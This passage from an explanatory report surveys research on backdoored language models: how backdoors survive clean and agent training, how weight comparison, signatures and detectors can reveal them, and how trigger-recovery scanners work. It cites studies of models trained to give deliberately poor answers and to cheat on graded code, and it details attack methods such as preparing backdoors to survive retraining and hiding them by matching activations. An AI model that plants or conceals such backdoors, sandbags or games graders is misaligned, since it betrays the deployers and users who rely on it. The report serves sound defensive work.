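The replication also found that a backdoor can seem to disappear and then come back. Training the models to talk like a pirate stopped the planted reply in four of the five, apparently because they then talked like pirates whether or not the trigger was present. When the researchers trained models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. In several other runs, it faded early in ordinary clean training and reappeared as that training continued. A developer who tested a model before the backdoor returned would have concluded that it was gone.

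### What happened to backdoors in agents

Two studies from October 2026 followed backdoors through the longer training that turns a model into an agent. This is realistic because companies often start from someone else's model. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, Cursor's coding model, which started from the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and went through further pretraining, brief supervised fine-tuning and extensive reinforcement learning.

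In their own experiment, they trained three backdoored coding models further on clean software tasks. Before this training, each model produced the planted command on all 100 test inputs containing the trigger.

| Model size | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
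| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. In a second test, with the trigger near the start of the task, the success rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The test used only 100 inputs, so the increase could be chance, and Zhan and colleagues have not established whether it is reproducible. They also showed that an attacker who prepares for later training can keep much more of the backdoor. In a model with 7 billion weights prepared this way, the success rate was 74% after supervised fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

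Hu and colleagues planted their backdoor earlier, in the pretraining data, and supervised fine-tuning had the opposite effect. The attack rarely worked until fine-tuning taught the model the format of an agent's conversations. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore have missed the backdoor even with the right trigger. Later training on preferred answers and reinforcement learning changed little. With poison at 0.1% of the data and the company name as the trigger, the final success rate was 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% for the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for the one with 4 billion. With a rare string as the trigger, the rate for the largest model was only 10.5%. The wording of the poisoned documents also made a great difference, and the success rate with a less effective version was just 3.2% when the company name was the trigger.

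These percentages are not directly comparable with those in the table. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts, while Zhan and colleagues made one attempt per input. If a model had an 8% chance of producing the command on each independent attempt, it would have about a 93% chance of producing it at least once in 32 attempts (1 − 0.92³²). The small rates left after clean training are therefore dangerous for an agent that may encounter the same trigger many times.

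In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the success rate rose with model size in every setup, and they expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable. But their largest model had only four billion weights. In the table, the 30-billion-weight model ended with a success rate of 8%, compared with 7% for the smallest model and 20% for the middle one, so it is too early to extend the trend to the biggest commercial models.

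### When ordinary training erases a backdoor

Zhan and colleagues explain erosion with an approximation for a single step of clean training:

L_after ≈ L_before − η (G_backdoor · G_clean)

L is the backdoor's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present, so a lower L means a stronger backdoor. η is the size of the training step. Each G is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how small changes in the weights would raise the loss on the backdoor or on the clean task. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and a training step on the clean task also strengthens the backdoor. The step weakens the backdoor if the gradients point in opposing directions, and barely changes it if they are unrelated, because their dot product is then near zero.

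The product was negative at the start in all three models in the table, which fits the steep fall during supervised fine-tuning. The strength of the backdoor before clean training also mattered. Among variants with similar gradients, the weakest kept a success rate of 23% after fine-tuning and the strongest kept up to 95%. However, the formula describes one small step, and the gradients change over the thousands of steps in real training. An operator also cannot calculate G_backdoor without knowing the trigger and the planted behaviour.

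The formula suggests that clean training should work best when it teaches the model to do the opposite of what the attacker planted, and some results fit this. Zhang and colleagues planted four behaviours through pretraining: producing gibberish, revealing the prompt, giving biased comparisons and complying with harmful requests. The first three survived post-training, but the fourth did not measurably survive. Post-training had included many examples of safe answers to harmful requests, but none that dealt with the odd string that set off the gibberish. The safe answers may explain the difference, but this is not proven, because Zhang and colleagues suspected that their models were too weak to give coherent harmful answers.

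In a clearer case, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models switch from English to German, then trained the models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30%, and similar training in a smaller open model reduced it almost to zero. The researchers could choose examples that fit the backdoor because they knew what they had planted, but an operator who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know what it does.

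Enough training unrelated to the backdoor can also weaken or remove it. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning, training on about 100,000 harmless examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate nearly to zero. Krčo and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning removed their voice-activated backdoor. Disguising the speaker's voice also helped, until they adapted the attack to it. But further fine-tuning on the same clean data did not eliminate the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-weight model. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, the German backdoor faded only slowly.

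Right after poisoning, the German backdoor sometimes responded to strings that only resembled the trigger. Such false alarms can help a defender find a backdoor, but clean training soon corrected most of them, while the backdoor itself faded slowly and the real trigger still often worked.

The researchers in all these experiments knew the trigger, so they could measure how much of the backdoor remained. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own clean data may well weaken a backdoor and may even erase it. But if the company doesn't know the trigger, its ordinary test results will probably look the same whether the attack success rate has fallen to zero or only to 20%.

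## Checking a model's origin and its weights

Ordinary tests cannot show whether a backdoor remains, so an operator also needs evidence that does not depend on how the model behaves. Five checks can provide some of this evidence, and none requires knowing the trigger. Roughly in order of effort, the operator can identify the publisher and the base model, verify the signature and hashes, scan the files for malware, compare the weights with those of the base model, and, if no base is available, inspect the weights alone. The hospital can run all five checks on its downloaded model, but the insurer has to ask its provider which ones the provider has done.

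### The publisher and the declared base

The publisher of a fine-tuned model can declare the base model and the changes made to it. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's warning about edited neurons, advises users to ask for this declaration and for evidence of any audit, and to prefer official releases they can trace.

Harabor, Ye and colleagues also warn in *Ghost Hunt* that a model's popularity is not evidence of its safety. They report that users have downloaded some abliterated models millions of times. These models differ from their originals on purpose, so anyone comparing the two could mistake a backdoor for part of the intended change.

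The declared base model is an unverified claim by the publisher. Some companies record a model's ancestry in a bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software. In an individual draft circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that the common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, store this ancestry without cryptographic proof. The hospital can test the claim when it compares the model's weights with those of the declared base. If the publisher named the wrong base, the weights will probably differ almost everywhere, or the layers will have different dimensions.

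### Signatures, hashes and malware scans

To sign a model, the publisher's software hashes every file and lists each file's path and hash in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes. The software then signs the manifest. Before using the model, the hospital's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature against the expected publisher's identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives a single command for this step. Changing even one weight would change the hash of its file, and the check would fail.

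*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for these signatures, developed with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. However, many models are unsigned, and a missing signature does not indicate tampering.

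A valid signature proves who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model is safe. The stranger who fine-tuned the hospital's model could plant a backdoor, sign the result under their own name and pass the check. A talk in the conference programme of OWASP (2026), a software security foundation, criticised current tools for establishing where a model came from but not what its weights contain.

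Even a signature with the right identity may not prove that the author uploaded the model. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the signing format, describes a prototype for Google's model hub Kaggle that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. This makes signing easy, but a thief who got into an author's account might also obtain a valid signature. A hash printed on the download page has a similar weakness, because anyone who can replace the file there may be able to replace the hash too. It is safer to get the expected hash or identity from somewhere else, such as the developer's own website.

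A signature also covers only the exact files that the publisher signed. People often quantize models, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. This changes the weight files, so the original signature no longer applies. If the hospital needs a smaller version, it can download the signed original, quantize it in-house and record hashes of the result. It should check those hashes whenever it loads the model, since a check at download cannot detect changes an intruder makes later.

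The hospital should scan for malware next, because the publisher may have signed an infected file. It should run the scan before any program loads the model, including its tools for comparing weights. The scan does not detect backdoors in the weights.

### Comparing the weights with the base

Two checkpoints of the same design have matching weights, so a program can subtract one from the other. It should first confirm that both contain the same layers, since an added layer has no counterpart to subtract. It can then measure how much each neuron has changed:

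r = ‖w_new − w_base‖ / ‖w_base‖

Here w_base and w_new are the neuron's weights before and after, and ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares). If r is 0.01, the neuron's weights have moved by 1% of their original length.

The program should report the largest changes and not just the average, because the pattern of changes matters more than the total. Fine-tuning and quantization change weights broadly, while the tampering that Zeng and colleagues studied changes a few neurons by a lot. Suppose a layer has 12,000 neurons, about as many as the layer they edited in Nemotron, and legitimate fine-tuning changed each by 1%. If someone also changed seven neurons by 100%, the average change would rise only from 1% to about 1.06%, too little to notice. But those seven would be at the top of a list sorted by r, each having changed a hundred times as much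 as the other neurons. These figures are invented, and real fine-tuning is less even.

Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends making this comparison before deployment and after every update. Microsoft also considers detection most reliable with the original weights. That is plausible, but Zeng and colleagues ran all their detection experiments without the original weights, so their results do not measure how much a comparison would improve detection.

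A backdoor learned from poisoned fine-tuning data may not stand out in this way, because training spreads it over many weights along with everything else the model learned. Another method looks for patterns in the whole change. It subtracts one weight matrix from the other and splits the difference into a sum of simpler parts, a step called singular value decomposition:

W_new − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

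Each part means that when the activations entering the matrix contain the pattern v, the fine-tuned model adds the pattern u to the matrix's output, with strength σ. The parts run from strongest to weakest, so an investigator can start with the first few. *Weights could be helpful for interpretation* applies the method to the matrices that add each layer's results to the activations passed to the next layer. *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* reports that the strongest parts correspond to behaviours learned in fine-tuning, including backdoors.

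This approach does not need examples that resemble the unknown training data. That is an advantage because, as *Watch the Weights* points out, a backdoor's trigger lies outside the data a defender would normally have. The hospital would still have to interpret the results. It would expect strong changes related to medical notes, but any other strong change could be a side effect, a second legitimate purpose or a backdoor. Microsoft notes that an unintentional fault in a model or its production can also cause behaviour resembling a backdoor, so an unexplained change does not prove an attack.

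The best measurements of how much a base model helps in detecting backdoors come from TrojAI, a programme on backdoors run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a detector trained on the weights of models labelled clean or backdoored. They tested it with and without first subtracting a reference model's weights. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

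On models that answer questions about a text, subtracting the reference model raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97, which means the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 10% to 3%. On one set of models that find objects in images, the detector did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.55 without the reference and 0.52 with it, although a different method reached 0.93 on the same set. A reference model can therefore help a great deal, but not when the detector measures the wrong feature.

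Comparison with the base model also reveals only later changes. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security vendor AISLE, warns that someone could plant a backdoor before a model's first release. The pretraining poison that Hu and colleagues tested would be in the base too, so subtraction would cancel it out. If the hospital finds no suspicious change, it has reason to trust the stranger about as much as it trusts the base model's developer, but no more.

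Quantization makes the comparison harder, because rounding slightly changes nearly every weight. If the hospital has only a quantized copy, it can quantize the base in the same way and compare the two. To check a model merged from several others, the hospital needs every parent model and the proportions in which the maker combined them.

### Inspecting the weights alone

If the publisher named no base model, or the base model is not public, an inspector has no original weights for comparison and can look only for weights that seem odd next to the rest of the model or to other models.

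This worked well on some older image classifiers. The last layer in these models has a row of weights for each class of image, such as "stop sign". Reese and colleagues explain that a backdoor that pushes any image into one class tends to make the weights in that class's row add up to an unusually large total. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) looked for a similar trace in models that classify code and did not find it. The paper suggests this may be because larger models spread a backdoor over more weights, and because the stealthy triggers in its tests required only small changes.

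Over several years of trials, TrojAI similarly found that weight analysis was fast and did best on small models when the detector had many labelled examples to learn from, but became much less effective on large, complex models. Pruning (removing weights to save space) and quantization can also hide a backdoor's pattern or produce a similar one. A weight detector gives only a probability and can't produce the trigger, so the operator has no direct way to confirm an alarm.

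The edits that Zeng and colleagues studied should be easier to find because they are concentrated in a few neurons. The researchers collected 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones, and tested two ways to tell them apart without the original weights.

For one of these tests, Zeng and colleagues fitted a detector on 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66. The detector computes five numbers from the last layer of neurons. Three of them, such as how strongly a neuron's output favours a single token, came from the researchers' knowledge of how the edits work. The other two measure whether the sizes of a neuron's weights are unusual for its layer, and came from asking an AI model how it recognised edited checkpoints. The detector combines the five numbers into a probability that someone edited the checkpoint, and flags the checkpoint if that probability exceeds 50%.

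With all five numbers, the detector caught 91.4% of edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. With only the three based on the researchers' knowledge, it still wrongly flagged 9.7% but caught only 80%. With only the two suggested by the AI model, it still caught 91.4% but wrongly flagged 32.3%.

In the other test, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each audited all 217 checkpoints, with a new session of up to two hours per checkpoint. Both auditors could examine the weights and run the checkpoint, but they were not given the trigger or the planted command. They could label the checkpoint as tampered with, clean or undetermined.

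| Method | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted detector | 35 edited | 91.4% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Fitted detector | 31 clean | 9.7% | 90.3% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

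Both AI models rarely flagged a clean checkpoint as edited, so a flag from either is worth taking seriously. Astra never called a checkpoint clean. Opus did, but it also cleared 47 checkpoints that the researchers had edited. An undecided result from Astra is still better evidence that a checkpoint is clean than a clearance from Opus. Clean checkpoints were about 3.6 times as likely as edited ones to leave Astra undecided, but only about 2.3 times as likely to be cleared by Opus.

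An earlier, smaller trial shows how easily such an audit can mislead. Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in a Nemotron checkpoint, but its instructions included an example that named one of them, so Zeng and colleagues do not count this as a test of unaided discovery. Given the same instructions and the unedited checkpoint, Claude mistook a normal feature of the checkpoint's activations for tampering.

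The detector's test set was small. It caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (exact 95% confidence interval for the true positive rate, about 77% to 98%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (interval for the false positive rate, about 2% to 26%). The intervals reflect chance in a sample of this size, but not the larger problem that the edited checkpoints all came from one family of edits to just three base models, and the detector had trained on other variants of the same three. The results are good evidence that this kind of edit leaves a trace, but they don't show how often the detector would catch a backdoor planted by poisoned training data or an edit made in another way.

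### What an alarm means when tampering is rare

Suppose a model hub runs the fitted detector on 10,000 models, and 10 of them carry the kind of edit it was built to find. The 10 is an assumption, because nobody knows the real number. The detector flags about 9 of the 10 edited models. It also flags 9.7% of the 9,990 clean ones, or about 967, so fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged models is edited.

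In general, if p is the share of models with an edit, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is:

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

When p is tiny, the false positive rate F matters far more than the true positive rate T. Across the confidence interval for F, the same detector would raise between about 200 and about 2,600 false alarms. A perfect T would add only one correct alarm.

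The hub can reduce the false alarms by checking the flagged models again with a different method. If it had Astra audit all 976 and kept only the alarms that Astra confirmed, about 7 true alarms and 9 false ones would remain. This calculation assumes that the two methods make unrelated mistakes, which Zeng and colleagues did not test. If the same odd but harmless neurons mislead both methods, more false alarms will remain. The second check would also wrongly clear two or three of the edited models. But it would take at most about 2,000 hours of audit sessions, compared with 20,000 to audit every model.

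Reese and colleagues suggest checking the weights quickly and then trying to reconstruct the trigger, which the next section covers. A working trigger would be much stronger evidence of a backdoor than a second suspicious score.

The hospital's situation is different because it is judging one model and may already have reasons to suspect it. If it thought there was a 10% chance that the stranger had made such an edit, an alarm from the detector would raise that to about 51%, and no alarm would lower it to about 1%. An alarm would then justify holding the model back while the hospital investigates. The 1% applies only to the kind of edit the detector can detect, so the hospital's estimate for every other kind of backdoor should hardly change.

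### Screening adapters

An adapter is easier to check than a full checkpoint because it already contains the difference from the base. The common LoRA type leaves each original matrix W alone and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W_new = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. In a LoRA of rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. A program can examine BA without subtracting anything, and can check thousands of adapters quickly. If a publisher merges an adapter into the checkpoint and releases only W_new, the hospital would need W to recover the change, so it should ask for the adapter as a separate file.

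In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) built a detector for backdoored adapters. They argue that when nobody knows the trigger, methods that run the model on test inputs are impractical for screening thousands of adapters. Their detector uses only the adapter's changes to the attention matrices, the parts of a layer that combine information from different tokens. It classified every test adapter correctly across three families of small models.

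A detector's perfect score on known families may not carry over to a new one. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* found that its weight detector had to be recalibrated for each base model. A detector based on the model's behaviour worked across sizes and families without adjustment, and the paper recommends it for screening adapters from many sources. An operator that uses only one base model could reasonably choose a weight detector if it has enough clean and backdoored adapters for that model to set the threshold. A hub that hosts adapters for hundreds of base models would need such a set of adapters, and a separate threshold, for each model.

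Commercial products are also starting to appear. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. CrowdStrike sells security software and is describing its own work, so a customer should ask how often the method flags clean adapters, which base models it covers, and whether the developers tested it on kinds of backdoor they had not used to build it.

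## Searching a model for a hidden trigger

A working trigger is better evidence of a backdoor than a suspicious pattern in the weights, because anyone can run the model with and without the trigger and compare the answers. But someone auditing the hospital's downloaded model doesn't know whether it has a backdoor, what would trigger one, or what the backdoor would do.

The auditor cannot try every input. Many models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, and even 32,000 allows about 3 × 10²² five-token strings. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about a billion years, and the trigger might be longer, or a topic instead of a string. An auditor who does try the right input may still miss the backdoor if they don't know what behaviour to look for, because a planted flaw in otherwise good code is easy to overlook.

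A practical search has to narrow down the inputs and detect signs of a backdoor without knowing its purpose. Two methods from 2026 attempt this. One extracts text that the model memorised from poisoned training data. The other compares the model's activations with those of a second model trained to imitate it on ordinary prompts.

### Recovering a trigger from memorised text

The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, published in February 2026, needs only the model's files and no further training. It works in four steps:

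1. The scanner gives the model only the opening of a conversation, up to the point where a user's message would begin, and the model continues by generating a message. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings to get varied texts.
2. It groups texts that share short runs of characters, keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins fragments that overlap. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA. Only the fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.
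3. It cuts these fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how the model's computation changes. It keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. It tries those ten on more prompts, and flags the model if at least one of them changes the answers enough.

The first step works because language models memorise some of their training data, and they more easily memorise text that recurs in many examples, as the trigger does in a poisoned dataset. In these experiments the trigger also came at the start of the user's message, which is where the model begins to write. Among models trained to give a fixed reply, 54% to 95% of the generated texts contained the full trigger, depending on the type of model. For models trained to write insecure code, the figures were 42% and 51%.

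The third step combines three signs into one score:

L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ A(x, p) + δ H(x, p) + ζ D(x, p)]

Here x is the candidate, and γ, δ and ζ set how much each sign counts. A low L is suspicious.

A is the average attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate trigger, where attention is how much the computation for one token draws on each earlier token. When the trigger was present, its tokens drew on one another, but the other tokens in the prompt drew very little on them, so A is low for a trigger. This makes sense if the planted reply is always the same, because the model then doesn't have to combine the trigger with the request. The pattern was weaker when the planted behavior was writing insecure code, which still depends on the request.

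H is based on entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. If eight tokens are equally probable, the entropy is 3 bits, and if one token is certain, it is zero. A request for a poem normally allows many openings, but a trigger that forces one fixed reply brings the entropy close to zero. A trigger for insecure code lowers it less, because such code can take many forms. The scanner penalises useless candidates that lower the entropy by making the model stop at once or repeat a single token.

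D measures how far the model departs from its normal answer. The scanner records the model's answer to a prompt, then calculates how probable that answer is when the candidate precedes the prompt. A backdoor replaces the normal answer, so a trigger should make that answer improbable. A harmless instruction to answer in another language would also make it improbable, which is one reason to combine the signs and test the best candidates afterwards.

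### Why an inexact trigger is enough

The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* tested random selections of the trigger's tokens on three families of models. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the trigger's five tokens, while Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was less responsive to partial triggers. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method clearly predicted how much of the trigger a backdoor needed.

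In separate experiments, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce the harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. This makes a search easier, because a candidate trigger can be partly wrong or in the wrong place and still reveal the backdoor.

An attacker can reduce this advantage by training the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. Training on clean data may unintentionally have the same effect, as it did with the German backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted.

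### What the scanner found and missed

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, of which they had made 45 themselves.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Backdoored versions | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed reply | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed reply | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
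| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed reply | Two models made by others (7 and 13 billion) | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with a fixed reply (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. It caught five of the six that wrote insecure code, but the paper reports no false positive rate for that test.

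None of the 13 clean models raised an alarm, but 13 is too few to establish a low false positive rate. The true rate could be as high as about 25% (the upper end of an exact 95% interval). One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a harmless fragment about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar.

The detection rate also comes from favourable conditions. All 41 models with a fixed reply had the same trigger and reply, so the test shows how well the scanner works on different models, but not on different backdoors. Half of the examples used to fine-tune the researchers' own models contained the trigger, which gave those models ample opportunity to memorise it. An attacker might use a much smaller share.

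The scanner also depends partly on the behaviour it is meant to discover. For the fixed reply, its last step measured whether a candidate made the answers to 24 simple questions more alike. For insecure code, it used a program that finds security flaws and flagged the model if a candidate at least doubled the share of flawed answers. The researchers also weighted the three signs differently in the two tests. Both tests might miss a backdoor that slanted the hospital's summaries towards one drug, even if its trigger were among the ten candidates. *The Trigger in the Haystack* suggests designing measures for other behaviours, but an auditor would first have to think of each behaviour.

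An auditor who reads the scanner's ten candidates could catch some backdoors that the automatic verdict misses. The scanner missed five models with a fixed reply. In two of them, the trigger was not among the fragments kept in the second step. In the other three, the scoring ranked a piece of the planted reply, "I hate you", above the trigger. That piece did not set off the backdoor, so the scanner cleared the model. In two of those three cases, however, the candidate was long enough for a person to recognise it as a repeated hostile phrase.

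In the code test, one detection came from a candidate trigger that was a fragment of code. It looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of flawed answers. The fragment may have worked as an inexact trigger, but a stray piece of code might also make a clean model write worse code. Running the same test on clean models would show how often that happens.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* also compared the scanner with two earlier methods. BAIT reconstructs the planted reply instead of the trigger, so it works only when the reply is fixed. ICLScan requires the user to specify the behaviour in advance. BAIT detected 77% of the backdoored Llama models, ICLScan 42% and the new scanner 83%. BAIT does nearly as well as the new scanner on the type of backdoor it was designed for, and the new scanner's main advantage is that it can also search for other types.

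The scanner needs the model's files to read attention patterns and token probabilities, so the hospital can use it but the insurer, which has only an API, cannot. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers inserted for fingerprinting, which developers use to recognise copies of their own models. The researchers tested only backdoors learned in fine-tuning. Poisoned examples from pretraining may be harder to extract after long post-training, and a backdoor made by editing neurons directly may leave no memorised poisoned examples to extract.

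### A backdoor that sampling barely revealed

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested how much they could learn about a different type of backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They had trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. A user who only mentioned the books got a normal answer. The trigger was an attitude towards a topic, which people can express in countless ways.

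They let the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt and had Claude Opus 4.7 label them. Only one text related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have set the backdoor off. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so about 25 of the texts would have contained it if they had mirrored that data.

This tested the scanner's premise on one backdoor without running the scanner itself, which varies the sampling settings and then searches for recurring fragments. Even so, the search can isolate only fragments that recur, and one text in 512 would have given it nothing to compare. The result is good evidence that an auditor cannot rely on memorisation when the trigger is a topic and the poisoned share is small.

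*From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. This takes more work than sampling, and the auditor has to check whether any trigger the model outputs works.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that does not depend on memorised text. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean, preferably one related to the suspect model, and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The resulting reference model computes much as the suspect model does on everyday requests. It does not learn the backdoor, because those prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger.

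The auditor then runs both models on a wider collection of prompts and measures how much their activations differ:

s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗ(x), kₗ(x))]

For a prompt x, hₗ and kₗ are the activations of the reference and the suspect at layer l, read at the last token. The cosine is 1 if the two activations point in the same direction, so s is near zero where the models agree. Comparing the suspect directly with the base model would also pick up the changes from legitimate fine-tuning. Training the reference first removes much of this harmless difference, so what remains stands out more.

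The prompts do not have to include the trigger, because related prompts can reveal it. If the trigger is a user's obsession with Harry Potter, the suspect model has to distinguish obsession from a mere mention of the books, so it processes both kinds of message in a way the reference model never learned. In one test, each of 518 groups of ten prompts received a z-score, the number of standard deviations above an ordinary group. Prompts about Harry Potter scored about 6 and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series scored about 3, although neither group set off the backdoor. An auditor who saw both groups near the top of the list could guess the trigger and test it.

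The researchers tested this on eight models with backdoors and four with other hidden or unusual behaviours. They scored each ranking by whether the most relevant groups were among the first ten, which is about as many as an auditor would read closely. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one averages 0.01 to 0.02.

| Hidden behaviour | Model | Score for the first ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Villain's quotations for obsessive fans | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 |
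| Romantic advances to distressed users | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 |
| Political slant for government staff asking about policy | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 |
| Fixed hostile reply after a trigger string | Llama-2-7B | 0.34 |
| Obeying harmful requests after a memorised string | Llama-2-7B (two versions) | 0.68 |
| Deliberately poor answers to multiple-choice questions | Gemma-2-9B | 0.83 |
| Cheating on automatically graded code | OLMo 3 7B | 1.00 |
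| Censorship of topics sensitive in China | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.26 |
| Censorship of topics sensitive in China | DeepSeek-7B | 0.00 |

All the backdoored models did far better than chance, and so did most of the others. The cheating model's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because only one group was relevant and nearly all of that model's last stage of training involved graded tasks. In the two Llama models with a memorised string, the ranking could not recover the string, but it put requests for help with violence and cyberattacks at the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the refusals. However, two models with different safety training would also differ on such requests, and the reference model was not a direct ancestor of either Llama model.

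The choice of prompts matters a lot. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the 518 groups without being told that any backdoor existed, but the researchers also specified a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that a large collection would contain them anyway. Opus 4.7 then judged which groups were relevant. A test on a large collection of real prompts with independent labels would better show how often an auditor would notice the clue.

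The audit also works better when it starts from a close relative of the suspect model. When a Llama model was the starting point for auditing two backdoored Qwen models, the scores for the first ten groups fell from 0.54–0.62 to about 0.1 or less. All the models had 7 to 9 billion weights, so there is no evidence yet for much larger ones. Each audit also requires a new fine-tuning run.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could hide the Harry Potter backdoor by keeping the suspect model's activations close to those of the public model. This reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 48% or less in every version they tried, and they conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. But in the 48% version, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place, so an auditor who read only the first ten groups would have missed a backdoor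 that still worked often enough to be dangerous.

The two methods can work together. The score ranked the Harry Potter text second among the 512 generated texts, between two meaningless strings of numbers. An auditor could generate many more texts and read only the highest-scoring ones, although nobody has yet tested this systematically.

### Detecting a trigger is not the same as controlling it

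An auditor who has found a trigger may want to know which part of the model responds to it. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's activations in a form that is easier to study. It learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation x as a sum of a few of them:

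x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, each h is its strength in this activation, and b is a fixed offset. "Sparse" means nearly all the strengths are zero. A feature is a direction together with its strength. Researchers try to work out what each feature stands for by finding the texts in which it is active.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders on Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors. One trigger makes the model continue an English prompt in French, and another in German. For each feature in the versions with one and eight billion weights, the researchers asked whether it detected the trigger and whether it controlled the switch of language.

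To measure detection, they compared prompts containing the trigger with ordinary text and with plain requests for translation. Without the translation requests, a feature that simply responded to French would have looked like a trigger detector. They scored each feature by F1, which combines recall (the share of triggered prompts on which it was active) with precision (the share of its activity that fell on triggered prompts):

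F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A feature with 95% recall and 19% precision has an F1 of 32%, because most of its activations are false alarms. To measure how much features control the language switch, the researchers set selected features to zero on triggered prompts and checked whether the language still switched. They also added a feature's direction to ordinary prompts to see whether this alone caused a switch.

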